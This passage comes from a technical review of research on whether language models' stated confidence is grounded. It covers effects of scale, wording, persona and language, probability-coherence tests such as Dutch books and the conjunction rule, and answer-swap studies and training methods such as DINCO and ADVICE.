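The odd scales also made the confidence figures less useful, which matters more than the round numbers. Dai and Wang measured this with metacognitive efficiency, a measure from psychology that compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it could, given the model's performance on the task. A score of 1 means that confidence separates them as well as it could, and 0 means that it doesn't separate them at all. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on the ordinary scale, 0.72 on the scale from 3 to 38 and 0.69 on the scale from 60 to 100. Every model did best on a scale from 0 to 20, where GPT-5.2 scored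 0.95.

So the choice of numerals affects how much information the ratings carry, but they carry a good deal even on the strangest scales. If GPT-5.2 had only been picking favourite numerals, its efficiency would have been near zero on every scale. One weakness of the design is that the models answered each question and rated the answer in the same reply, so the answers could differ from scale to scale.

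### Rewording the request for a fixed answer

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, did keep the answers fixed. They put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and dropped one whose correct answer was disputed. They then asked each model for its confidence in its original answer in three ways: with a standard request, with a paraphrase of that request, and by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong.

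Compared with the standard request, the other two wordings changed the stated confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For someone who accepts only answers with a stated confidence above 0.8, these changes would reverse the decision on between 4% and 9% of answers.

| Model | New request | Average shift | Moved by 0.2 or more | Crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
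| DeepSeek Flash | Chance of being wrong | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chance of being wrong | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

Most of the confidence figures evidently changed little, though a few changed a lot. The ranking of the answers by confidence also stayed fairly stable. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with the paraphrase and to 0.909 with the reversed request, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.920 to 0.944 with the paraphrase. These scores are high for stated confidence, and they would be hard to explain if the wording of the request determined the figures.

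However, the study is too small to be strong evidence. With 99 questions, 4% is four answers. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so one error with an unusual confidence figure can shift AUROC noticeably. Meyer and colleagues also didn't repeat the standard request unchanged to see how much the results vary by chance. DeepSeek ran at temperature 0, which should keep that variation low, but Sonnet ran at its provider's default setting, so some of its shifts may not be due to the wording.

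The timing of a confidence request may matter more than its wording. When DeepSeek gave its confidence together with its answer, it was well calibrated. Its ECE was 0.029 and its accuracy was 0.909, so its average confidence was at least 0.88. When it was asked about the same answers in a second request, its average confidence was 0.776. That drop of at least ten points is larger than either of DeepSeek's average shifts from rewording.

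### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

A model's stated confidence can also stay the same across rewordings because it never changes at all. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) therefore measure three properties together in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. *Robustness* means that confidence stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that don't matter. *Stability* means that it stays the same across answers with the same meaning, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy". *Sensitivity* means that it changes when the meaning of the answer changes.

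The first two have the same form, where SD is the standard deviation of the confidence figures for one question:

robustness = 1 − average SD across prompts

stability = 1 − average SD across equivalent answers

For sensitivity, Xia and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. They take the average gap in confidence between an answer from the largest group and one from the smallest, and compare it with the average gap between answers within the largest group:

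sensitivity = average of |gap between groups − gap within the largest group|

None of these needs an answer key, so a tester can use them on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

In a simulation, Xia and colleagues generated 100,000 questions with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ten answers to each. One estimator used each question's exact difficulty but ignored the answers, so it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. Its ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 would look excellent on a benchmark, and its stability was a perfect 1, but its sensitivity was 0.

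They then tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. Stated confidence came close to the pattern of the simulated estimator. On science questions it scored 0.99 for robustness, 1.00 for stability and 0.03 for sensitivity. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the scores were 0.98, 0.98 and 0.07. Another method asks the model whether an answer is true and uses the token probability of "True" as the confidence. Its sensitivity was 0.18 on the science questions and 0.25 on PopQA. The models therefore had a signal that distinguished between answers, but their stated confidence reflected little of it.

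The high robustness score is limited evidence because the ten prompts differed only in how they asked for an answer, with wordings such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". None changed the confidence scale, so the result is compatible with the failures that Dai and Wang found. Sensitivity measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a model that was always more confident in the worse answer could score well.

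### Examples and remarks in the prompt

If stated confidence and token probability came from the same internal estimate, they should rise and fall together. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question in eight sets of multiple-choice and classification questions, the models gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the study compared that score with the token probability of the chosen option.

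The two measures were barely related from one question to the next, with an average correlation of 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Comparing averages for each model, task and prompt gave a higher correlation of 0.48. But much of that came from mixing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The tuned models tended to score higher on both measures. Among the tuned models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero.

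A low correlation doesn't by itself mean that stated confidence is imitated. Zhang and colleagues stress that token probability is an imperfect measure of certainty. In larger instruction-tuned models, it is often so close to 1 that there is little variation for stated confidence to match. A second-order evaluation of the answer, like the kind Kumaran and colleagues describe, could also differ from token probability for good reasons.

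Their changes to the prompt are more informative, though they tried each on only three small models. In one experiment, the researchers varied the confidence scores attached to worked examples in the prompt. When two examples had the same score, the models' own scores bunched together. When an example had a very high score, the models mostly wrote 8, 9 or 10. Scores that were close but different, such as 5 and 6, gave the best results. The examples were about other questions, so their scores were no evidence about the answer being rated. But they did show the model how to use the scale, and base models in particular depend on examples for that.

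That excuse doesn't apply to the other experiment, in which the researchers put a remark before the task. Some remarks praised the model's earlier work, some criticised it ("Your last answer was full of mistakes") and some were irrelevant ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy").

| Remark | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
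| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Praise raised confidence most, but criticism raised it too. If a model treated criticism as evidence about its own reliability, its confidence should have fallen. Since the sentence about the toaster raised confidence as much as the criticism did, part of the effect may come from adding any sentence to the prompt. The shifts were only two to four percentage points. The weaker correlations are the bigger concern, because they mean a remark changed which answers got high scores, as well as the general level of confidence. Telling the models to match their confidence to their token probabilities had no significant effect on either measure.

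### Seven languages

Confidence is harder to compare across languages than across other formats, because a model may know more in one language than in another. If it answers fewer questions correctly in Hindi than in English, its confidence should be lower in Hindi. A shift in confidence between languages is evidence against grounding only if accuracy doesn't shift with it.

Terranova and colleagues asked 23 versions of open models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, professionally translated, in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Calibration was best in English, and significantly better than in every other language except French. Accuracy was also higher in English, but language still affected calibration after they adjusted for accuracy, so the gap isn't only due to the models knowing less in other languages. However, these comparisons pool stated confidence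 with token probability and repeated sampling, and they use averages for each language. To see how much stated confidence alone changes with language, a tester would have to translate the same answer into all seven languages and ask the model how confident it is in each version.

Phrases also need a separate table of values for each language. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for lower and upper bounds on how confident an AI model seemed in 80 hedged answers. The average range was 0.39 to 0.61 in English, 0.47 to 0.69 in Italian and 0.34 to 0.60 in Japanese. The midpoint of the Italian range is 0.11 higher than that of the Japanese range. A tester who used English values for both languages could mistake that gap for a change in the model's confidence. The gap may also come partly from the answers themselves, because GPT-5 mini wrote them for each language and may have hedged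 more strongly in some languages than in others.

### Personas

Ulmer and colleagues found that calibration varied with the role a model played. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tighter controls on Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They told each model to act as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In one conversation the model answered ten science questions, and in another it read the questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly.

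Accuracy stayed about the same across personas, but stated confidence rose for the expert and fell for the layman in all three models. Xu and colleagues also assigned personas by race, gender and age. Llama and Claude were less confident as women than as men, again with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o's figures were nearly uniform. The findings on race are hard to use because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, while its conclusion describes them as underconfident.

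Imitation would explain the expert and layman results, since text by or about experts sounds surer. But a low score is also a sensible prediction for a layman, and the model's mistake, if it makes one, is to keep answering as it normally would while playing that role. The experiment therefore shows that a persona can override any estimate the model has of its own accuracy. It doesn't show whether the model bases its stated confidence on such an estimate when it has no assigned role.

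All three models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on current ones. The closest newer result is a small check by Dai and Wang, who told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster. Its metacognitive efficiency hardly changed, but that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so its overall level of confidence could still have changed. A replication would also have to check accuracy again, because *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test and one of the two sources of Xu and colleagues' questions. If a persona makes a model less accurate, its confidence should fall, and a rise would be a worse failure than the one Xu and colleagues found.

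### Consistent habits and noisy estimates

A simple model of stated confidence helps to show how far one can trust the procedure in each direction. Let e be the model's internal estimate for an answer, h the figure that habit suggests in a given format, and w the weight of habit, from 0 to 1. Then

stated confidence = (1 − w) · e + w · h + noise

A model that always writes 95%, or the equivalent in another format, has w = 1 and the same h in every format. Its stated confidence is perfectly consistent but entirely imitated. B and W are both zero in this case, so the share is undefined, which at least serves as a warning.

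Model C from the previous section writes 0.9 for capitals and 0.5 for battles. If it does so in every format, W is zero and B is 0.04, so its share is a perfect 1, even though its figures depend only on the type of question. The tester can correct for this by calculating the share separately for capitals and for battles. Model C's figures never vary within either type, so it then gets no credit.

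Noise causes errors in the other direction by making a grounded model look less grounded. Suppose a fully grounded model (w = 0) has estimates with a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, and turning an estimate into a number or phrase adds noise with the same standard deviation. Then B is 0.01 once the noise in the averages is removed, W is also 0.01, and the share is 0.5. Averaging each question's figures over four formats takes a few more requests, but it cuts the noise variance to 0.0025 and raises the share to 0.8.

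Converting phrases to numbers can realistically add this much noise. The best automatic method Terranova and colleagues found for turning hedges into numbers missed the native speakers' average by 0.075, about as much as the largest average shift in Meyer and colleagues' study. Models also use the same phrase at different levels of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* measured the confidence behind a phrase as the share of repeated answers that didn't contradict the answer containing it. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence on one dataset was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from other datasets. A tester who assigns "likely" a single value will therefore see some inconsistency even if the model's estimates are good.

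Habit pulls every figure towards the same value, while noise raises some figures and lowers others. Noise therefore largely cancels out over many questions. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it moves a format's average over 1,000 questions by only about 0.003. If percentages average 0.95 and reversed requests 0.60 for the same answers, as they do for Model F, noise can't explain the gap. The model might still be consistently misreading one of the scales, but then the answers would keep the same order of confidence in each format. If that order disappears, little of the stated confidence can have come from a stable estimate.

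## Checking whether the numbers obey the rules of probability

Changing the format doesn't change the claim, so the confidence shouldn't change either. An evaluator can also ask about different claims whose probabilities are related, such as whether a bridge needs repair and whether it doesn't. Those two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the evaluator can tell without inspecting the bridge that 80% and 30% can't both be right.

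### The rules and the Dutch book

Four rules cover most of these tests:

- A claim and its negation sum to 1: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- If exactly one of several options is true, their probabilities sum to 1.
- A conjunction is no likelier than either of its parts: P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).
- The product rule holds: P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A).

Probabilities that obey the rules are *coherent*. The classic argument for coherence treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. Suppose a model writes 0.8 for "the bridge needs repair" and 0.3 for "the bridge doesn't need repair". A bettor who buys both bets at those prices pays 1.10 and gets back 1, because exactly one bet pays out. The bettor therefore loses 0.10 whatever the state of the bridge. If the two figures summed to 0.90, a bettor who sold both bets would lose the same amount. A set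 of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

Some rules catch habits that others miss, as two models that always write the same number show:

| Rule | Always 0.95 | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation | Sum is 1.90: fails | Sum is 1: passes |
| Four exclusive options | Sum is 3.80: fails | Sum is 2: fails |
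| Conjunction no likelier than its parts | Equal: passes | Equal: passes |
| Product rule | 0.95 against 0.90: nearly passes | 0.5 against 0.25: fails |

### Betting against forecasts of share prices

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for the most profitable Dutch book against each of 15 models. They showed a model 60 days of returns for an unnamed share and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four bins: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise or a large rise. The bins combine into 14 events, such as "any fall". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation, and the researchers repeated this for 100 pairs of share and date.

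In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share would fall slightly, 0.3833 that it would rise slightly, and 0.8167 that it would do one or the other, but the first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A trader who bought a third of a unit of each separate outcome at these prices and sold a third of a unit of the combined outcome would make 0.011 whatever the share did.

Andrews and Sarkar report this guaranteed profit per unit of total stake. For the bridge it is 0.05, because the trader puts half a unit on each bet. It also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. The nearest coherent pair is 0.75 and 0.25, and each probability has to move by 0.05 to reach it. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 is equivalent to giving a claim and its negation probabilities that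 sum to 1.40. Even the lowest average, 0.002, is about 40 times what rounding could produce.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five passes for 95% of the questions, so averaging the passes barely improved its coherence. A tester who only repeated each question would have seen very steady forecasts and missed that the probabilities were inconsistent with each other.

Incoherence depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events in one request, its incoherence almost disappeared. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) points out that a model that sees the options together can make them add up by simple arithmetic, so this result is weaker evidence of a settled view than it seems. Incoherence rose when the user made irrelevant remarks, such as mentioning a phone battery at 70%. It rose most when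 the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some remarks raised it about tenfold.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though accuracy varied far less than coherence did. These results all come from one kind of forecast, in which even an expert has little evidence to work from. The experiments with wording used only one model.

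### "True" and "false"

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested the negation rule on small open models that play people in a simulated social network. Each simulated person sees a claim, their own previous probability for it and their neighbours' probabilities, and gives a new probability. They then replaced the claim with its opposite and subtracted each probability from 1. For example, a person who had put 0.7 on "the token is red", with neighbours at 0.2, now saw "the token is blue" with their own probability at 0.3 and their neighbours' at 0.8. Both requests contain the same information, so the two replies should sum to 1.

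For Qwen3-4B they summed to 1.18 on average across 2,304 such states. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations the average was 1.19, and it was much higher for claims the fact-checkers had supported (1.35) than for those they had refuted (1.02). One explanation is that the model tends to agree with whatever claim it is shown, but this tendency can't be constant, because the average sum in the simulation fell to 0.89 when the model could also see the original source.

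Imel and Qi then built 24 miniature worlds with exactly two possible outcomes and tested three models on them. Swapping a claim for its opposite caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as the shift from a paraphrase, so ordinary sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the result. Chance doesn't explain it either, because Qwen's discrepancy remained even when it could see the evidence and gave the same reply in all 80 repetitions of each request. Still, about three quarters of Qwen's pairs were exactly consistent in that condition. The models have only three to four billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

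### Questions with two steps

A model can't be more likely to correctly answer "In which city was the director of *Fight Club* born?" than "In which city was David Fincher born?", because the first question takes the extra step of identifying the director. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested this rule on two-step questions, mainly with a Qwen reasoning model of 30 billion parameters. The model's stated confidence broke the rule on 4.9% of questions, while agreement between 16 repeated samples broke it on 31%.

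Stated confidence did better only because it was nearly always close to 1, and values of 1 also satisfy the product rule. These high values broke the rule for exclusive options. When the model gave several different answers to the same question, its stated confidences should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 5.1 on average.

The 31% is harder to interpret because it counts violations of any size, and some may be noise, since agreement between only 16 samples varies by chance. Matta and colleagues argue that more samples expose inconsistency instead of removing it, but their supporting comparison is about paraphrased questions.

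Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder rule on seven recent models. The *law of total probability* says that

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) · P(X given z)

where the sum runs over every possible value of some unknown z. Suppose X is a news report being true and z is whether its source is careful. A model that puts 0.7 on a careful source, 0.9 on the report if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless should put 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 on the report. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one to fit the others.

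GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from the totals implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. A fixed habit of writing high numbers could not produce such close agreement. When the text gave every probability and the question was pure calculation, all seven models were almost exactly right. The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts and evidence given only in words, such as "most sources are careful". On those claims, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was 0.80 on the log-odds scale, or about 19 points for a probability near 50%.

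Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting incoherence from noise. The gaps for GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average size, 0.26 in log-odds. GLM's gaps scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several replies would remove most of the incoherence. Gemini's gaps mostly kept the same direction on a given question, so asking again would not help. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right, but it still makes incoherence a useful warning sign on questions without an answer key.

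### Asking for several estimates

If a model gives incoherent probabilities when asked separate questions, asking for several probabilities at once might help. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tests this with short character sketches. In one, Tomasz is a keen birdwatcher, and the model has to estimate the probability that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. That probability can't be higher than the probability that he drives a long-haul truck.

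Four model configurations gave the conjunction a probability 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to its less likely part, when they rated the statements separately than when they rated them together. This doesn't necessarily mean more violations, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash still rated the conjunction below its less likely part on average when rating the statements separately.

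Jhang also asked for five estimates of the same probability, each with a weight, and found no confirmed effect on conjunctions. In a follow-up on problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points. Weighting the same five estimates instead of taking their plain average made a difference of only 0.05 points, so the request for weights had changed the estimates themselves.

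### Dividing by the total

Wang and Stengel-Eskin used the rule for exclusive options to develop DINCO, a method for correcting confidence. They started from the premise that models are suggestible about things they have learned little about. A model that hasn't learned when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born may give 1980 a 60% probability when asked about 1980, and 1990 a 60% probability when asked about 1990.

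DINCO has the model answer a question, produce rival answers and rate each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer c_0 by the total:

normalised confidence = f(c_0) / max(1, f(c_0) + Σ_c f(c) · w(c))

Here f is the model's confidence in an answer, the sum runs over the rivals, and w(c) gives less weight to a rival that repeats another or doesn't contradict c_0. If a model gives 0.6 to its own answer and to each of two rivals, its confidence falls to 0.6 / 1.8 = 0.33. If it gives 0.9 to its answer and 0.05 to each rival, its confidence stays at 0.9. DINCO then averages the adjusted confidence with the agreement between repeated samples.

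On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence across ten candidate answers was higher on average when its own answer was wrong. If its confidence had reflected its lack of knowledge, the total would have been lower on those questions. Dividing each confidence score by the total reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. Adding agreement between samples improved ECE to 0.097 and AUROC to 0.879.

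Those scores use the token probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct. The method helped less when the model wrote its confidence as a number. For GPT-4.1 on a set of hard factual questions, agreement between samples alone had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.607 for normalised stated confidence and 0.605 for the full method. ECE improved, however, from 0.220 for agreement to 0.161. Similarly, when Jhang rescaled probabilities for three exclusive options, one measure of error fell, but there was no confirmed gain in accuracy.

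Dividing a model's stated confidences by their total can't add knowledge. If the model writes 0.9 for every candidate answer, each one becomes 1/2 when there are two candidates and 1/5 when there are five. The stated confidence doesn't affect the result, which depends only on how many candidates the model could think of. That count may reflect how hard the question is.

### Is coherence a fair demand?

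Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that whether norms of rationality apply to a language model depends on how it was trained. They don't apply to a model trained only to predict text, because its task is to match what people write, and people often contradict each other. If half the writers in its training data assert something and half deny it, incoherent probabilities may be a sign that the model has learned well.

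They do apply, on this view, once developers train a model to be truthful, because incoherent probabilities are needlessly inaccurate. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set there is a coherent one with a better Brier score however things turn out. Take the bridge again and add the squared errors for the two claims:

| | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge needs repair | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.130 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |
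| It doesn't | 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.130 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's confidence by comparing the token probabilities it gives "yes" and "no". But the accuracy argument applies to any numbers meant to be close to the truth, including stated confidence.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how imitation alone can produce incoherence. Suppose two authors write a training text, each equally often. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. The one who asserts it writes 80% of the formal text and 20% of the casual text. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. A trader could buy a bet on the claim at 0.2, sell it at 0.8 and make a certain profit of 0.6. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the predictor is already perfect. Its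 probability changes with style because style was evidence about what the author would say in the training text, even though the style of a user's question is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

Another defence of incoherent models is that separate conversations contain different information. Wang and Stengel-Eskin allow that 60% for both birth years "may not be strictly irrational", since a user who mentions 1980 might have a reason to. Matta and colleagues reply that a person who answers "Will it rain?" and "Will it rain and be cold?" in different conversations still has to obey the conjunction rule. The defence can explain a modest excess when a user proposes the claim, but not 60% for each of ten birth years. It also has little force in DINCO, where the model itself generates the competing claims.

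However, people and machines can only be coherent up to a point, so neither should be expected to be completely coherent. Checking whether a large set of logically connected claims is coherent is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method is fast on all such sets.

### Coherent without evidence, incoherent with it

Passing all of these tests would not show that a model's confidence is grounded. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by precisely 150%, which is absurd but coherent. Model C, which writes 0.9 for capitals and 0.5 for battles, could also pass by writing 0.1 for "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" and dividing the remaining 0.1 among the other cities.

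Failing this check doesn't show that confidence is imitated either. Suppose a model writes 0.8 for "needs repair" and 0.3 for "doesn't" when the corrosion is severe, and 0.4 and 0.7 when it is mild. Both pairs sum to 1.10, so a trader could make a guaranteed profit from either, but the model still gives repair a higher probability when the corrosion is worse. People's probabilities can also break the rules. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) summarises psychological research showing that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to about 1, but those for three or more exclusive options sum to more than 1. A doctor whose probabilities for five possible diagnoses total 130% may still have read the scan carefully.

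If a model's stated probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 1.4, they can't both be faithful reports of one coherent estimate. At least one of them depends on something else, such as which of the two claims the user mentioned.

### Repairing and training coherence

The simplest repair is to average a model's probability for a claim with 1 minus its probability for the negation, so 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.75 and 0.25. For a fixed pair of replies, this never worsens the Brier score averaged over the two wordings, but the result can score worse than the better reply alone because it mixes in the worse one. When Imel and Qi applied this repair throughout a simulation, the final result beat the better wording for only one of their three models.

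Which answer is more accurate depends on the model. Potash found that when Gemini 3.8 Flash was incoherent, the total implied by its separate answers was usually closer to the truth than its direct answer. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was closer on average. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found a sharper contrast between two systems that sort customer requests into 150 types. Joy multiplied each system's probability for a broad category by its probability for a type within that category. Choosing the type with the highest product, instead of asking for the type directly, cut one system's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised the other's by 21.3.

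Developers can also train models to be coherent. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated trader and penalised them for every guaranteed profit the trader could make from the token probabilities of their answers. Profits from violations of the negation rule fell about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended up giving uninformative probabilities. The rule doesn't prevent this, since a model that always writes 0.5 satisfies it. When the training also rewarded calibration, the models became coherent without losing accuracy on their tasks.

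A larger model, with seven billion parameters, had the opposite problem. Its measured incoherence was close to zero, but on most questions it gave probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 1 for a claim and 0 for its negation are coherent even when the claim is false. The training did not reduce factual errors.

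## Changing the answer while keeping the question

An evaluator can also keep the question fixed, give the model a different answer to rate, and check whether its stated confidence changes. If a model states the same confidence in "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, that confidence either depends only on the question, as Model C's does, or comes from a habit of sounding sure.

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before it answers, which can only estimate whether it will solve the problem, from its confidence afterwards, which should estimate whether the particular answer is right. The answer-swap test checks whether a model asked for the later estimate is really giving the earlier one.

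A model can reasonably state equal confidence in two answers if they mean the same thing, or if both are guesses at a fact it never learned, such as a birth year. The most informative comparison is therefore between a right answer and a wrong one to a question the model can usually answer.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025, formally published in 2026), in *ADVICE*, ran this test on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question in the trivia set TriviaQA, they sampled 30 answers from the model and removed duplicates. For two multiple-choice sets, they used the four listed options. The model then rated each answer on a short scale, such as 0 to 9. They recorded the probability the model gave each point on the scale and compared these distributions for each pair of answers to the same question.

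Their measure was the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD), which is 0 when two distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they don't overlap at all. If P and Q are the distributions for two answers and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_c P(c) ln(P(c) / M(c)) + ½ Σ_c Q(c) ln(Q(c) / M(c))

where the sums run over the confidence labels c. Take a scale with only two labels, "high" and "low", and a model that gives "high" a 90% probability when it rates "Canberra":

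| Probability of "high" for "Sydney" | JSD |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.010 |
| 60% | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0.102 |
| 10% | 0.368 |

Most JSD values were close to zero for both models on all three datasets, with a long tail of larger ones. Seo, Lim and Kim treat two distributions as similar if their JSD is 0.1 or less, which is a generous cutoff. If "high" stands for 0.9 and "low" for 0.1, the 60% row represents a fall in average confidence from 0.82 to 0.58, yet the two distributions would still count as similar. The concentration of values near zero is therefore better evidence than the share of pairs under the cutoff.

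Some of the pairs may be the same answer in different words, and those pairs should have a JSD near zero even in a perfectly grounded model. Removing exact duplicates leaves these answers in, and the paper describes no step that merges them. If 30 samples leave six different strings, and four of those are ways of writing "John F. Kennedy", then six of the 15 pairs compare two versions of the same name.

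But equivalent answers can't explain the whole result, because the values were also near zero on multiple-choice questions, where the options normally mean different things. They stayed near zero when Seo, Lim and Kim compared only right answers with wrong ones. Xia and colleagues, who did group answers by meaning, measured similarly low sensitivity in other models. When Seo, Lim and Kim replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, Llama and a third model, Mistral 7B, still stated high confidence.

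Seo, Lim and Kim also examined the models' internals with two methods. *Attention rollout* combines a model's attention weights across its layers to estimate how much each part of the text draws on earlier parts. By this measure, the stated confidence drew much less on the answer than on the question. *Integrated gradients* increases the input step by step from zero to its real value and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token. By this measure, the answer contributed less to the stated confidence than the word "user" and the marker that opens the text, neither of which affects whether the answer is right.

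These two checks are weaker evidence than the swaps. Attention weights show where information could have come from, but a model can attend to a token without its output depending on it. The gradient results come from individual examples. Other experiments on internal activations suggest that models do use the answer when they state confidence. The section on internal states discusses how the two findings might be reconciled.

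### Training a model to take account of its answer

Seo, Lim and Kim used this diagnosis to design a training method, also called ADVICE. From 4,000 TriviaQA questions, they kept those the model answered correctly and paired each correct answer with a wrong one the model had produced in random sampling. For "Which state renewed Mike Tyson's boxing license in 1998?", the pair was Nevada and California. This left about 1,000 training examples for Gemma and Llama and 2,000 for Mistral.

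Training then reduced the sum of four penalties. One preserves the model's ability to give the correct answer. The others act on confidence, where μ is the average confidence in an answer:

difference = max(0, 0.6 − JSD)

margin = max(0, 1 − (μ_right − μ_wrong))

sum = |1 − (μ_right + μ_wrong)|

The difference penalty forces the two distributions apart but doesn't specify which answer should have the higher confidence, while the margin penalty does. If the model puts 0.9 on Nevada and 0.8 on California, the margin penalty is 0.9 and the sum penalty is 0.7. Both reach zero only when the model puts 1 on Nevada and 0 on California.

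Stated confidence became much more informative, including on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which played no part in the training:

| Dataset | Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.562 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 2 9B | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.516 | 0.747 |
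| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.692 |
| MMLU | Gemma 2 9B | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 0.353 | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.627 |

Seo, Lim and Kim report accuracy for two models, and it changed by at most about three percentage points in either, so better answers can't account for most of the gain. When they repeated the padding test after training, confidence fell sharply, as it should when there is no answer to rate.

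On SciQ, a set of easy science questions, the training made calibration worse. Gemma's ECE rose from 0.049 to 0.142 and Llama's from 0.037 to 0.079. The models get over 90% of these questions right, so they were well calibrated before training, when they always gave a high number. After training, Gemma's stated confidence was off in nearly always the same direction. It must have been too low, because a model that is right more than 90% of the time can't be overconfident by 14 points. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers may have lowered Gemma's confidence too far. Its AUROC on SciQ still rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

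Seo, Lim and Kim conclude that ignoring the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. Their training doesn't quite establish this, because it also taught the models which answers were right, and that could improve their confidence without making them attend to the answer. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains for a good Brier score without contrasting pairs of answers, had a higher AUROC than ADVICE in four of six comparisons on the two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and LogiQA.

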